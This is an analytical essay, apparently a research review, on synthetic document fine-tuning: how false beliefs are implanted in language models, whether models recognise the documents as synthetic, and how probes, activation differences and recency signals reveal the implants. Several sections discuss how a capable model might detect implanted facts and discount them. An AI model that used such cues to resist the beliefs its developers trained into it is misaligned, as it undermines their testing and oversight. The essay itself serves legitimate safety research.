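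The other aims of revision may explain why Claude reacted this way. The instructions also called for documents that agreed with the universe context and supported the implanted claim more directly. Real authors usually have other things to write about, so a newspaper profile of a bakery might mention the oven temperature once or not at all. A profile that repeatedly mentions 450°F looks odd even if every name in it is filled in. The revised text is also still machine-written. In tests by Russell and colleagues, GPT-4o's paraphrases of its own articles were no harder to detect than the originals.

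Claude Sonnet 4 may have had an advantage because Claude models wrote the documents and did at least some of the revision. If it can recognise the habits of Claude models, revision by one would give it more evidence that a document is synthetic. Slocum and colleagues did not test any of these possibilities. They conclude that advanced models are already well aware that the documents are synthetic when prompted to think about it. Claude's ratings fit that conclusion, but without its ratings of natural documents, we can't tell how often it would mistake those for synthetic ones.

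The original Llama's ratings were already so high that revision could hardly have raised them. They could have fallen a lot, but removing placeholders was evidently not enough to lower them. One round of revision still strengthened the implanted beliefs, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the documents looking more natural, at least by Llama's ratings. The most likely causes are greater consistency and more direct support for the claim.

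The slight improvement among the fine-tuned models is harder to interpret because the paper does not state whether each model rated the version it had trained on. If so, the models trained on revised documents may have believed the claim more firmly and therefore rated the documents as more realistic. If the same model rated every version, it may have rated the revised documents higher because they were more like the ones it had trained on.

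### Three explanations for the change after fine-tuning

The simplest explanation is that the claims seem true to the model after fine-tuning. The original Llama had probably learned from real news reports that Kansas rejected the amendment, so a report of its approval looked fabricated, and the model may have treated that as evidence of machine authorship. Fine-tuning removes this cue because the report now agrees with what the model has learned. The ratings could therefore change even if the model's judgement of the writing did not.

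How much this explanation matters depends on the missing prompt. A document can be both model-generated and realistic, as a chatbot's accurate summary of an election is, but Slocum and colleagues describe the results as though "model-generated", "synthetic" and "realistic" marked positions on a single scale. If the prompt asked how realistic the documents looked, a model that had come to believe the Kansas result would have a good reason to change its rating without changing its mind about who wrote them.

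A second explanation is that the model learned to predict these documents during fine-tuning, so their invented names, phrases and layouts are no longer unusual to it. It may have become familiar with the exact documents, the subject's vocabulary, or general patterns in Claude 3.5 Haiku's writing, and each would affect the ratings of a different range of documents. The paper does not state whether the rated documents still carried the label DOCTAG. If they did, the label could have had a similar effect, because it would have been unusual to the original model but familiar to the fine-tuned ones.

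The familiarity explanation works only if the model treats text it knows well as normal human writing. Machine-written text is unusually predictable to a language model, and a model that treated predictability as a sign of machine authorship would have raised its ratings after fine-tuning.

The third explanation is that fine-tuning weakened the model's judgement in general. This stage trained the model only to predict documents, with no examples of following instructions or rating text. Its ratings might have drifted towards the middle of the scale or dropped for all texts.

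These explanations lead to different predictions about documents that the fine-tuned models never rated. The table shows the expected change in how synthetic each kind of document looks after fine-tuning on one false fact.

| What changed | New synthetic documents on the same fact | Synthetic documents on other false facts | True synthetic documents on other subjects | Natural web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
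| The claim now seems true | Less synthetic | No change | No change | No change |
| The exact documents are familiar | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| The subject's names and phrases are familiar | Less synthetic | No change | No change | No change |
| The generator's style is familiar | Less synthetic | Less synthetic | Less synthetic | No change |
| Judgement has weakened | Less synthetic | Less synthetic | Less synthetic | Ratings change too |

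The table's predictions hold only if the same generator wrote all the synthetic documents and the other subjects are unrelated to the implanted fact. The belief explanation can also be tested without fine-tuning. If the original Llama called documents synthetic partly because they were false, it should have rated true synthetic documents as less synthetic than false ones. And a model that has come to believe the false Kansas result should rate genuine reports of the true result as more synthetic than it did before, whereas familiarity with the synthetic documents gives it no obvious reason to.

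### What the paper's other experiments suggest

Slocum and colleagues do not report ratings for new documents on the same fact, documents on other facts or true synthetic documents, but some of their other results bear on the explanations. The best support for the explanation that models believe the implanted fact comes from tests that asked them to find what was false in a text consistent with it. The fine-tuned models usually failed unless the fact was among the least plausible. One of them read an account of the Kansas amendment passing, with a note that a model with some false beliefs had written it. The fine-tuned model objected confusedly to a detail about the resulting abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed. A model that accepts the central falsehood can no longer use it as a reason to call a document synthetic.

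The results for obviously false claims are different. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Rating a document's realism is more like criticising it than like solving a physics problem, so belief in the law should have had little effect on ratings of the gravity documents. A large change in those ratings would point to one of the other explanations. Slocum and colleagues report that the fine-tuned models found their training documents more realistic, but the paper's text does not give the size of the change for each fact.

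The only documents rated more natural than C4 after fine-tuning were ones with plausible claims. This also fits the explanation that the model came to believe the claims, because SDF implants plausible claims more firmly. But the documents on plausible facts may already have looked more natural before fine-tuning. The original Llama rated documents on "most" facts as highly synthetic, which implies some exceptions. If the Kansas documents started closer to C4 than the gravity documents did, an equal change in both ratings could have moved only the Kansas documents past C4.

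The critique tests also provide some evidence that judgements of truth and origin affect each other. When Slocum and colleagues asked a fine-tuned model to criticise a false answer, it was sometimes moderately better at spotting the falsehood if they attributed the answer to another model rather than to itself. Information about the author therefore changed the model's assessment of the contents. The belief explanation requires the contents to change the model's judgement of the author, which is plausible but untested.

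The evidence is mixed on whether familiarity explains why the synthetic documents overtook C4 pages in the ratings. The training mixture contained equal numbers of each, so if training on any kind of text makes that kind look more realistic, C4's ratings should have risen too, making them harder to overtake. But a model learns far more about the next synthetic document from 40,000 documents by one generator about one claim than it learns about the next web page from 40,000 unrelated web pages. Llama had also already been trained on a great deal of web text, so it had less to learn from the C4 half.

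Fine-tuning can change what a model produces as ordinary text. Slocum and colleagues measured how SDF had shifted a small Qwen model's activations on unrelated web pages, then pushed the activations further in the same direction. The model responded to random prompts with text resembling the synthetic documents in style and content. This model was trained without the measures that reduce salience, so the shift may be weaker in the models that did the rating.

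General weakening of the models is the least likely of the three explanations to account for the whole result. It would narrow the gap between the ratings of synthetic documents and web pages, but it would not explain why the synthetic documents were rated higher. The models could also still write code, make numerical estimates and argue at length. They may still have become somewhat worse at rating documents, which is a much narrower task.

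### How much weight the ratings can bear

Forty documents are enough to establish a large difference. If ratings on a ten-point scale had a standard deviation of 2, the average of 40 would have a standard error of 2/√40, or about 0.32, and a 95% margin of error of about 0.6. A change of three or four points would be easy to detect, but the "slight" effect of revision might not be. Having both models rate the same documents makes the comparison more precise. But documents about one fact share a universe context and a generator, so 40 of them provide less evidence than 40 unrelated documents would.

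Slocum and colleagues also asked the original Llama to rate the plausibility of each false fact from 1 to 10, but these ratings only weakly predicted the success of SDF. The probability that Llama gave to the false answer in a two-option question was a much better predictor, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures, meaning that it accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts. The model's probabilities therefore contained information about plausibility that its stated ratings did not. Its ratings of realism may also miss information that its probabilities contain, which is a reason to distrust them.

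A forced choice between two documents would make use of those probabilities. A researcher would show the model a synthetic document x and a natural document y of the same genre, label them A and B, and ask which one a model had written. Because models often prefer one label regardless of the contents, the researcher would then repeat the question with the order reversed and average the two results:

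s(x, y) = ½ [ log (p(A | x, y) / p(B | x, y)) + log (p(B | y, x) / p(A | y, x)) ],

where p(A | x, y) is the probability of the answer A when x comes first. A constant preference for A raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels out. A positive score means that the model favours the correct answer. The share of positive scores would give an accuracy that researchers could compare directly with the detection studies, which they can't do with an average rating.

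The realism ratings also come from only a few models. Slocum and colleagues tested implanted beliefs in the Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4.1 families, but they report realism ratings only from Llama 3.3, its fine-tuned copies and Claude Sonnet 4. All of these are much worse than the strongest models of 2026 at identifying machine-written prose. If the newer models rely more on style and less on whether a claim is true, fine-tuning them to believe the claim should change their ratings less. That is a guess, and if anyone has repeated the ratings on a 2026 model, the result is not well known.

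Repeating the comparison would take little new work. Donnelly and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B for a single pass through the documents about their invented company, and a researcher could ask the model to rate a sample before and after that training. Because the company is invented, the documents contradict much less of what the model had already learned than the Kansas documents do. The original model might still treat the company's behaviour as odd. But training would have fewer contradictions to remove, so a large change in the ratings would be better evidence that the model had become familiar with the documents, rather than come to believe them.

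### An experiment to separate the explanations

A more decisive test would be a crossed experiment, in which several models with different training all rate the same varied set of documents.

1. Choose several events that took place after the original model's training data end, each with a true and a false version. Slocum and colleagues used some of these. The Syrian president Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024, for example, and in their false version his forces crushed the uprising. The original model has no record of either outcome.
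2. Have one generator write documents for the false version, then change only the statements about the outcome to produce a matching set for the true version.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each version, holding back some of the documents.
4. Ask the original model and every copy to judge the training documents, the held-back documents of both versions, synthetic documents on unrelated subjects, documents on those subjects by a second generator, and natural documents of the same genres.

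The unrelated subjects need to be chosen carefully, because an implanted belief might spread to neighbouring ones. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes to investigate whether this happens. In its example, a model that learns of a new planet discovered in 2025 might also come to expect new astronomy textbooks in 2026. Documents about textbooks would therefore be a poor choice of unrelated material for a model trained on the planet.

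Comparing the groups of documents would show how much each effect contributes to the total change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model rates every synthetic document 8 out of 10 for looking synthetic. After fine-tuning, a copy gives its training documents an average of 4, held-back documents of the same version 4.5, unrelated documents by the same generator 7, and unrelated documents by the second generator 8. Familiarity with the exact documents accounts for half a point of the four-point fall, the gap between the training documents and the held-back ones. The generator's style accounts for one point, the gap between the two generators. General weakening accounts for nothing, provided that the ratings of natural documents haven't changed either. The remaining 2.5 points come from the subject, through either belief or familiar names and phrases. This arithmetic assumes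 that the effects add up and that the ratings aren't bunched at the end of the scale.

The matching versions would help show how much of those 2.5 points comes from names and phrasing and how much from belief. Both mention Assad, Damascus and the same commanders in nearly the same words. If these names and phrases make the documents look realistic, a copy trained on one version should rate both about equally realistic. If belief is responsible, each copy should rate its own version as more realistic.

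This comparison doesn't completely isolate belief, because a sentence that states the outcome also becomes familiar after thousands of repetitions. Testing translated documents would help. Slocum and colleagues trained their models only on English documents, but the models gave answers consistent with the implanted facts just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. A Korean translation of a held-out document makes the same claim in words that weren't in the fine-tuning data. If the model also rates the translation as more realistic after fine-tuning, familiar wording can't be the whole explanation.

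Some models that Slocum and colleagues have already trained could provide tests without new fine-tuning. These models were trained only on paraphrases of the universe context, and they did about as well on direct questions as models trained on many kinds of document. A model like this affirms the claim when asked about it and has learned the names that go with it, but its fine-tuning included no imitation news reports or forum threads. If it also rates the usual synthetic documents as realistic, training on imitated genres is not necessary for the effect. If it still rates them as highly synthetic, the models trained on many kinds of document have probably adapted to how the generator imitates those genres.

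In another comparison, the researchers kept the amount of training the same but used fewer distinct documents. One of their false claims is that software developers widely use an "ignore below" comment and that most code reviewers skip whatever follows it. Belief in this claim fell from 80% to 50% when they replaced 40,000 documents with 2,000, which the model must have gone through about 20 times. This model should rate its documents as more realistic than the model trained on 40,000 does if ratings depend on familiarity with the exact documents, and as less realistic if they depend on belief.

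Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and less plausible facts needed more. If belief causes the change in ratings, the ratings should shift over the same range, and later for less plausible facts. During most of a 40,000-document run, the model would then no longer rate the documents as especially suspicious, and the original Llama's high ratings would describe only the early part of training.

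## What a fine-tuned model retains about the documents it was trained on

In the rating tests, the model could read the documents. After training, anything it retains about them is in its weights. Researchers can look for this by asking the model or by examining its activations and predictions, and the two approaches can give different answers. An outside analyst may have the original model for comparison, a list of the false claims and a sample of the training documents, none of which the fine-tuned model has. Even if an analyst finds a trace of the documents, the model may not be able to detect it, let alone interpret it.

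### Asking models what they had learned

Slocum and colleagues told fine-tuned models that their recent fine-tuning had included some false information, and asked what it might be. They counted how often the answer contained specific information about the implanted fact. For comparison, they asked the same question about true information.

Models trained only on synthetic documents sometimes named the implanted fact, about equally often in both versions. One model answered that it couldn't pinpoint exact falsehoods, then gave medical research as an area where errors are common and cited the ALS drug Relyvrio and its advisory committee as an example. Its fine-tuning documents covered that subject, but the model did not identify the implanted claim as false.

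A model that remembered the claim as false should name it more often when asked about false information, while one that believed it might name it more often when asked about true information. Equal rates fit neither account well, and Slocum and colleagues conclude that the models named the implanted fact because it was salient. The models' other behaviour supports this. For example, a model trained on the Relyvrio documents might bring up the drug when a user asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy.

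Mixing in an equal number of web documents made the models name the implanted fact less often, and adding the masked tag almost stopped them. Neither change weakened belief in the fact much, so the models still retained what the documents claimed. But the questions didn't include the tag, so a model's failure to name the fact is weak evidence that it has forgotten its training documents. Putting the tag in front of the question would be a simple check.

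Other questions worked better. In one test, four turns of help from a second language model, which hadn't been given the implanted fact, could lead the fine-tuned model to accurate answers about it. Asking a model whether it had any surprising or unconventional beliefs also often brought up the implanted fact, probably because the synthetic documents use words of surprise much more often than web text does. This suggests that a model can retain something of how the documents presented a claim as well as the claim itself, but it doesn't show that the model associates this presentation with machine authorship.

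None of these questions was about authorship. A closer test would tell a model that it had recently been trained on text written by a language model, or on text written by people, ask what the text was about, and compare how often the model named the implanted subject in each case. The test would also need models fine-tuned on natural documents about a single subject. If those models, when asked about machine-written text, named their subject as often as the models trained on synthetic documents did, the answers would again reflect salience.

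### What an analyst can read from the change in activations

Salience also has an internal counterpart, which an analyst can find without knowing what the model was trained on. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran original and fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the result:

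δⱼ = average of (hⱼ,fine-tuned − hⱼ,original),

where hⱼ is the list of activations at token j in the model's middle layer. The web text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so if training had affected only the model's treatment of, say, cake recipes, this average should reveal little about cakes.

The average difference in activations revealed a lot about the training documents. The researchers inserted it into an unrelated prompt and recorded which tokens the model then predicted. For a small Gemma model trained on false baking advice, the most probable token was "Culinary", and the Korean words for art and science were also near the top. They also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke, the baking model produced a heading about the science of a cake-baking method.

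Minder and colleagues tested how informative these activation results were by having GPT-5 use them to work out what each of 33 models, 20 of them produced by SDF, had been fine-tuned to do. With the results and five questions to each pair of models, GPT-5 identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. For an SDF model, though, naming the general topic counted as a success. GPT-5 reached the two highest grades, which required specific details, for 30% of models with the activation results and 1% without them.

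The traces probably come from the general bias towards the implanted subject that helps a model predict the synthetic documents. Minder and colleagues tested this by undoing the change in one direction only. They replaced the fine-tuned activations with

h̃ = P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖².

The matrix P picks out the part of the activations that lies along δ. The formula replaces that part of the fine-tuned model's activations with the same part from the original model and leaves the rest unchanged. If the fine-tuned model had overfitted to the subject, this replacement should make it worse at predicting the synthetic documents and better at predicting web text. Both happened in the Qwen and Llama models. The Gemma model also got worse at predicting the synthetic documents, but its result on web text was unclear because almost any replacement disrupted the model.

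Adding as few as 4,000 web documents to 40,000 synthetic ones weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, GPT-5's average grade never exceeded 2 out of 5. In one small Llama model, adding web text removed the traces but also weakened belief in the false facts. Most models in *Believe It or Not* were trained with the tag and on equal numbers of synthetic and web documents, so their traces are probably much weaker than the ones in these experiments.

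The analysis recovers the subject of the documents and something of their format, but neither shows that they are synthetic. A model fine-tuned on 40,000 real cookery articles would presumably also lean towards cakes. The difference might also contain the generating model's style, which all the documents share, but the grading was about subjects and aims. Diluting the training set with synthetic documents on many unrelated subjects, instead of web text, could help to isolate style, because it should weaken the trace of the subject but preserve any trace of the generator's style.

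The fine-tuned model can't carry out this analysis on itself in normal use, because the analysis requires the original model's activations and it has access only to its own. Its bias towards cakes affects what it writes, but it has no record of writing about cakes less before fine-tuning.

### Detecting a collection more reliably than a document

An analyst who has some synthetic documents can ask whether a model was trained on them. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) tested this in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, using Cosmopedia, a public collection of synthetic explanations and textbook-style passages. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on 10,000 of the documents for ten passes and held back others from the same collection. They combined several measures of how well the model predicted each document, using examples they knew the model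 had or had not trained on. The methods they compared this with included one based on how much the loss fell from the original model to the fine-tuned one.

Both groups of documents came from the same synthetic collection, so the test could not succeed merely because machine-written text is easy to predict. Naseh and Mireshghallah found this problem in membership tests comparing human and machine text. Because both groups were synthetic, the result measures how well an analyst can tell synthetic documents the model trained on from similar ones it didn't, not whether a text is synthetic.

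For single documents, the AUROC was 0.848, well above chance. But at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of held-back documents, the test identified only 15.2% of training documents. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5%, it identified 39%.

Training documents were easier to detect in sets than individually. Niu and colleagues drew sets of 30, 50 or 100 documents and tested whether the scores in each set differed from those of documents the model had not seen. The test flagged between 96.7% and 100% of sets, depending on their size, when half the documents came from the training data, but only between 9.1% and 26.2% when a tenth did. It was designed to flag about 5% of sets by chance.

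A rough calculation shows why. If the scores of training documents and other documents each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an AUROC of 0.848 means that training documents score about 1.45 higher on average, so the two curves overlap a lot. In a set of 30 documents, half of them from the training data, the average score rises by about 0.73. The average for 30 documents from outside the training data has a standard error of only 1/√30, or about 0.18, so a rise of 0.73 is easy to detect. If only a tenth of the set comes from the training data, the average rises by less than 0.15, which chance could easily produce. The actual test compares whole distributions rather than averages, but larger sets help it for the same reason.

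Knowing that a set contains training documents doesn't reveal which ones they are. Niu and colleagues tried to list the training documents while keeping wrongly included documents to about 10% of the list. They found fewer than a third of the training documents, even in sets made up entirely of them.

An analyst checking for synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) would usually have a more uniform collection, since the model trained on either all of it or none of it. But a model usually sees each SDF document only once, which probably leaves weaker traces than repeated exposure would. The analyst would also need unseen documents from the same generator for comparison. Otherwise, a difference in subject or style between the two sets could be mistaken for evidence of training.

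### Separating implanted falsehoods from truths

The traces described so far show what a model was trained on, but not whether it treats the contents as true. Probes can test this more directly. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to a model after SDF. The probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. The main exceptions were the most obviously false claims.

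Despite that result, the model might still represent implanted claims in a distinctive way that an ordinary truth probe doesn't detect. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained what they call adversarial probes, which could use any difference between the implanted falsehoods and genuine truths, as long as it was linear and held across subjects. The experiment had four steps.

1. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true facts in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, using synthetic documents for both.
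2. They chose 20 further facts that they did not implant. For each of the 60 facts, they wrote multiple-choice questions with a true and a false answer.
3. They trained a probe on the activations for 59 of the facts, labelling each answer as true or false.
4. They tested the probe on the remaining fact, then repeated the process so that each fact was the test case once.

Leaving out the test fact matters because a probe could otherwise learn that statements about bees are false and statements about Kansas are true. To succeed on a new subject, it needs a feature the subjects share.

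The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They failed on all the false claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its original training data end, and on three of the five about earlier events. For the claims where the probes failed, Slocum and colleagues found no linear feature that reliably separated the implanted falsehoods from truths. A more complex classifier might still find a difference, and five claims about earlier events is a small sample. The failures on later events are the least surprising, because the original model had learned nothing about those events that could contradict the documents.

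The 20 implanted truths prevent the probe from using synthetic origin as a shortcut. A probe using this shortcut would label an answer false whenever it agrees with the synthetic documents, regardless of whether it is true. It would label both answers correctly for each of the 20 implanted falsehoods, since the answer in the documents is false and the other is true, and both incorrectly for each of the 20 implanted truths. On the 20 facts that no synthetic document mentions, it would perform at chance. Its accuracy would be 75% without the implanted truths, but across all 60 facts it is 50%, no better than chance. A probe that succeeds on all 60 must therefore be using something else.

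Slocum and colleagues then removed the implanted truths to test how much the shortcut could help the probes. The probes became better at identifying the false claims about events before the cutoff, although they still largely classified two of the five as true. They also still classified all the claims about events after the cutoff as true. The researchers conclude that SDF leaves detectable traces associated with synthetic data, and they suggest that a very capable model might detect these traces and treat the associated facts as suspect.

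This result is the closest the probing evidence comes to showing that a model retains a sign of synthetic origin, but recent training could also explain it. The model learned every implanted fact from synthetic documents in the last stage of training, so a probe that improves without the implanted truths could be detecting either property. To separate the two, researchers would have to fine-tune the model on some facts from natural documents at the same time. If the probe gave similar results for both sets of facts, it would be detecting recent training rather than synthetic origin.

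### What the probe was using

A probe's direction in the activations is a long list of numbers. Slocum and colleagues interpreted one with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. The team compared the probe's direction with every feature and examined the 20 that aligned most strongly. A positive alignment score means that the feature pointed towards "true" in the probe, and a negative one towards "false".

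| What activates the feature | Alignment with the probe |
|---|---|
| False claims about geography and history | −0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories and unsupported claims | −0.29 |
| Hypothetical scenarios, such as a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light | −0.26 |
| Cautious or traditional choices | +0.31 |
| Labels in classification tasks, such as "true" and "false" | +0.33 |
| Things that are normal or statistically typical | +0.34 |

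The features for false claims and conspiracy theories are expected in a truth probe. The feature for labels probably reflects the probe's task of classifying statements. The feature for hypothetical scenarios suggests that the model represents some implanted claims partly as "what if" questions. The model may not have learned this from the documents, because several of the false facts, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, sound like hypothetical physics however a writer presents them.

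The features for normal things and cautious choices may be closer to genre cues. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe used them because the synthetic documents often present their claims as unexpected. If so, the model has attached the documents' tone to the claims, and an analyst can still detect that tone in a plain multiple-choice answer.

But the probe also had to classify the implanted truths correctly. If the documents about true facts used just as much language of surprise, tone could not help to separate the two groups. The explanation works only if the documents about false facts used more of this language, or if the false claims were themselves stranger. The paper compares word counts in synthetic documents with those in web text. Separate counts for documents about true and false facts would help to decide whether the probe detected the tone of the documents or the oddness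 of the claims.

Training on false documents may also affect how a model represents truths on other subjects. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes to estimate the probability that two Llama models gave to 40 simple statements. In the original 8-billion-parameter model, the average gap between true and false statements was 0.88. After SDF on one of three false facts, the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78, and true and false statements remained harder to separate with a new probe fitted to the changed model. Training on travel-booking dialogues or helpful conversations left the gap almost unchanged.

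Training on mathematics problems, however, reduced the gap to 0.75, about as much as training on false facts did. Training on a narrow subject may therefore be enough to reduce the gap, even without falsehoods. The experiment had no models trained on true synthetic documents, so it can't separate the effect of the falsehoods from that of the documents' uniformity. An analyst who found a reduced gap in an unknown model could conclude only that something had changed the model's representation of truth.

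### When a model learned something

*Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) provides direct evidence for the rival explanation of the probe results. Its experiments show that a model's activations can encode when the model learned about a subject, even if nothing else distinguishes that subject from the others.

One experiment used simple facts about 16,000 famous people, such as when and where each was born. The researchers replaced every name with a random alias so that the model could not use what it had learned about them in pretraining. They then divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on one group after another, with five passes through each. Afterwards they asked the model questions, such as who a particular alias was, and recorded its activations before it answered.

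The average activations for the six groups fell along a line in the order the model was trained on them. A probe could tell people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people left out of the probe's training. All six groups contained the same kinds of facts in the same kinds of sentences, so neither truth nor genre could explain the result. Most of the signal remained when the researchers also matched the groups on activation size and model confidence.

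The signal seems to reflect mainly how recently the model encountered the subject. Retraining the model on an earlier group moved that group to the recent end of the line, and longer training on a group also moved it in that direction. But recency can't fully explain the signal, because the order was still partly detectable after 30 more passes through all six groups mixed together. Probe accuracy fell to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

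An SDF fact is both recent and heavily repeated, since the model has just been trained on 40,000 documents about it, so it should lie far towards the recent end. The effect also appeared when Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the adversarial probe experiment, with the same parameter-efficient method that SDF uses. A probe there distinguished the first group from the last with about 85% accuracy. It is therefore quite plausible that the probes trained without implanted truths were detecting recent learning rather than synthetic origin.

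The timing of individual training examples was much harder to recover. In another experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. Probes correctly identified the stage that contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed even this signal. Together with the audit of Cosmopedia, this suggests that a model retains much more about the subjects of its recent training than about the particular documents. That would make it hard for a model to retain information about which news reports had looked fake and which had looked real.

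### Whether the model can use these traces

A probe gives an analyst access to the timing information, but the model's answers may not depend on it. To test whether a model could learn to report this information, Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model trained in two stages and fine-tuned it further on questions about which stage an alias came from, paired with the correct answers. The model then answered correctly for 79.8% of aliases that had not appeared in these examples. So a model can use the timing information to answer questions, at least after fine-tuning on labelled examples. It is still unknown whether models ever use it without such fine-tuning.

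Even a trained model would be a poor detector of rare implants at this accuracy. If one in 100 subjects were a recent implant, and the model were equally accurate about recent and older subjects, only about 4% of the subjects it called recent would be implants. A large SDF run might leave a clearer signal than this experiment did, and combining the model's answers to several questions on the same subject might also help.

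Recency is not evidence of falsehood either, because developers also use late training to teach models about new events and the models' own character. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that a model that had found one implanted falsehood might use its timing to find others. An absurd claim could then expose plausible ones from the same training run. In the model with 20 false and 20 true implants, though, this strategy would also cast suspicion on the true facts, so a model would still need another way to decide which of its recent beliefs to reject.

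In one test of belief, Slocum and colleagues told each model that its recent fine-tuning had included something false, and instructed it to answer from common sense and first principles rather than from what it had been taught. This lowered belief in the implanted facts only slightly. If the models could readily identify what they had learned most recently, the instruction should have had a larger effect.

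The models may also have retained the information without having learned to use it for this purpose. A follow-up experiment could train a model to report when it had learned various unrelated facts, then implant a false fact and repeat the instruction. If belief in the false fact fell much further than in a model without that training, the original models had probably retained a usable sign of recent training but had not learned to use it. If belief hardly changed, the ability to report when a fact was learned would not be enough to reduce a model's belief in it.

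## Which features of forum posts, news articles and papers mark an imitation

A model that discounted synthetic documents during training would have to recognise them as it processed them, using only the text and what it had already learned. Besides register and content, it could use a document's parts and their order, such as a headline followed by a reporter's name. It could also compare the document with what else it has learned about the people and events described. Missing information can also be a clue, since a model may have learned a great deal about Oxford but nothing about the Oxford Financial Mathematics Institute, which appears in the Fibonacci documents. Most synthetic documents contain several of these kinds of evidence, so it is hard to tell which kind a model responds to.

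### Traces of the generator's instructions

The crudest cue in SDF documents is a placeholder such as "[Name Here]", which Slocum and colleagues found in unrevised drafts. Chatbots probably leave placeholders because they often write letters and articles for users who will fill in the details themselves. A short program that searches for square brackets can catch most of them.

The words of surprise that Slocum and colleagues found in their documents are harder to remove because the task encourages them. A generator has about 500 tokens to state an odd claim, give some background and make it convincing, and it can do all three by presenting the claim as a discovery that overturned the accepted view. The universe contexts set the same tone. The one about Fibonacci ratios calls the pattern "one of the most fascinating discoveries" in its field and the research behind it groundbreaking.

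Words like "unexpected" can undermine the claim they are meant to support. If professional bakers had always baked cakes at 450°F, nobody would find the temperature surprising, and a recipe would give it in passing. A recipe that calls it unexpected makes sense only to a reader who is used to 350°F. In a report of a new scientific finding, the same word would be unremarkable. Whether this register seems out of place therefore depends on both the genre and the claim. Slocum and colleagues recommend that anyone using SDF to build test cases for auditors make sure the generator does not describe the facts as surprising.

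The need to reinforce a claim also leads to repetition. When Slocum and colleagues planned synthetic conversations for a variant of SDF, they put coverage of the claim ahead of authenticity. In their published example, a user asks for a reading list on professional baking, and the answer mentions 450°F four times. It also recommends a real textbook by Wayne Gisslen, which a reader could check and which presumably does not give 450°F as the standard temperature for cakes.

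In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) generated about 14.9 million documents about AIs that face a choice between good and bad conduct, then trained models on them to test whether such stories affect a model's behaviour. They published their prompt and several of the documents, so readers can see how the prompt shaped the text. The prompt specified a scenario, the action the AI took, the action it did not take, a list of topics and a document type. The researchers asked for text that was clear and easy to follow, but did not ask for it to look natural. One of the published documents is a news article whose headings follow the prompt almost point by point.

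| Instruction to the generator | Heading in the news article |
|---|---|
| Discuss how the AI took the action | What happened |
| Discuss why it did so | Why the AI did it |
| Discuss why it would not take the other action | Why it wouldn't choose the alternative |
| Focus on the AI's preferences and propensities | How the AI's preferences and propensities shaped the decision |

The words "preferences" and "propensities" also appear together in headings of the sample lecture transcript and the sample research paper. The paper contains a more obvious slip. It states that the AI did not consider letting a security flaw through to gain more autonomy for AI systems, "as suggested in the alternative action". The paper never describes such an action, so the phrase makes sense only to someone who has read the prompt.

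### Register analysis

Features of register are harder for a reader to notice but easier to count. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber published a list of 67 such features, which researchers still use. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) illustrates them with sentences from student reports. Two of the features, nominalisations and present participial clauses, come up repeatedly in studies of machine text. A nominalisation is a noun with an ending such as -tion, -ness or -ment, like "improvement". A present participial clause is built around an -ing verb, as in "after visualizing our data through histograms".

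*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) uses Biber's features to compare human writing with text by seven open models, including Llama 3.3 70B. The comparison covers BBC news reports, introductions to research papers, stories from a writing forum, how-to articles and transcribed conversations. In the main experiment, each prompt described the situation and the subject but included no human text. SDF generators work from similar instructions, so this comparison is more relevant than studies in which a model continues a human passage and can pick up its style.

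A program turned each text, cut to about 400 tokens, into a list of 67 frequencies. To compare 600 human texts with 600 machine texts, the researchers calculated

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y), where k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²).

Here x and x′ are the lists for human texts, and y and y′ are the lists for machine texts. The function k measures the similarity of two lists, which is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they diverge, at a rate set by σ. If both samples come from the same kind of writing, texts are about as similar across the samples as within them, and the terms nearly cancel. Two samples of human text were rarely more than 0.0025 apart on this measure. Every model's texts were more than 0.0025 from the human texts in every register.

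The distances would mean little without that human baseline, because people's writing varies too. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also accounts for this variation, dividing a model's shift in style by the normal variation between consecutive passages of human text.

Nieth and colleagues found that in nearly every register, the models used longer words, more nominalisations, more present participial clauses, more adjectives in front of nouns and fewer past-tense verbs than people did. These differences are signs of general machine style. Others belonged to one register, which makes them closer to genre cues. In the introductions to papers, models overused split infinitives and phrases joined in pairs. In news reports, they overused clauses like the one in "the graphs that are presented above". In conversation, they favoured constructions such as "the shop in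 which I bought it", where most people would say "the shop I bought it in".

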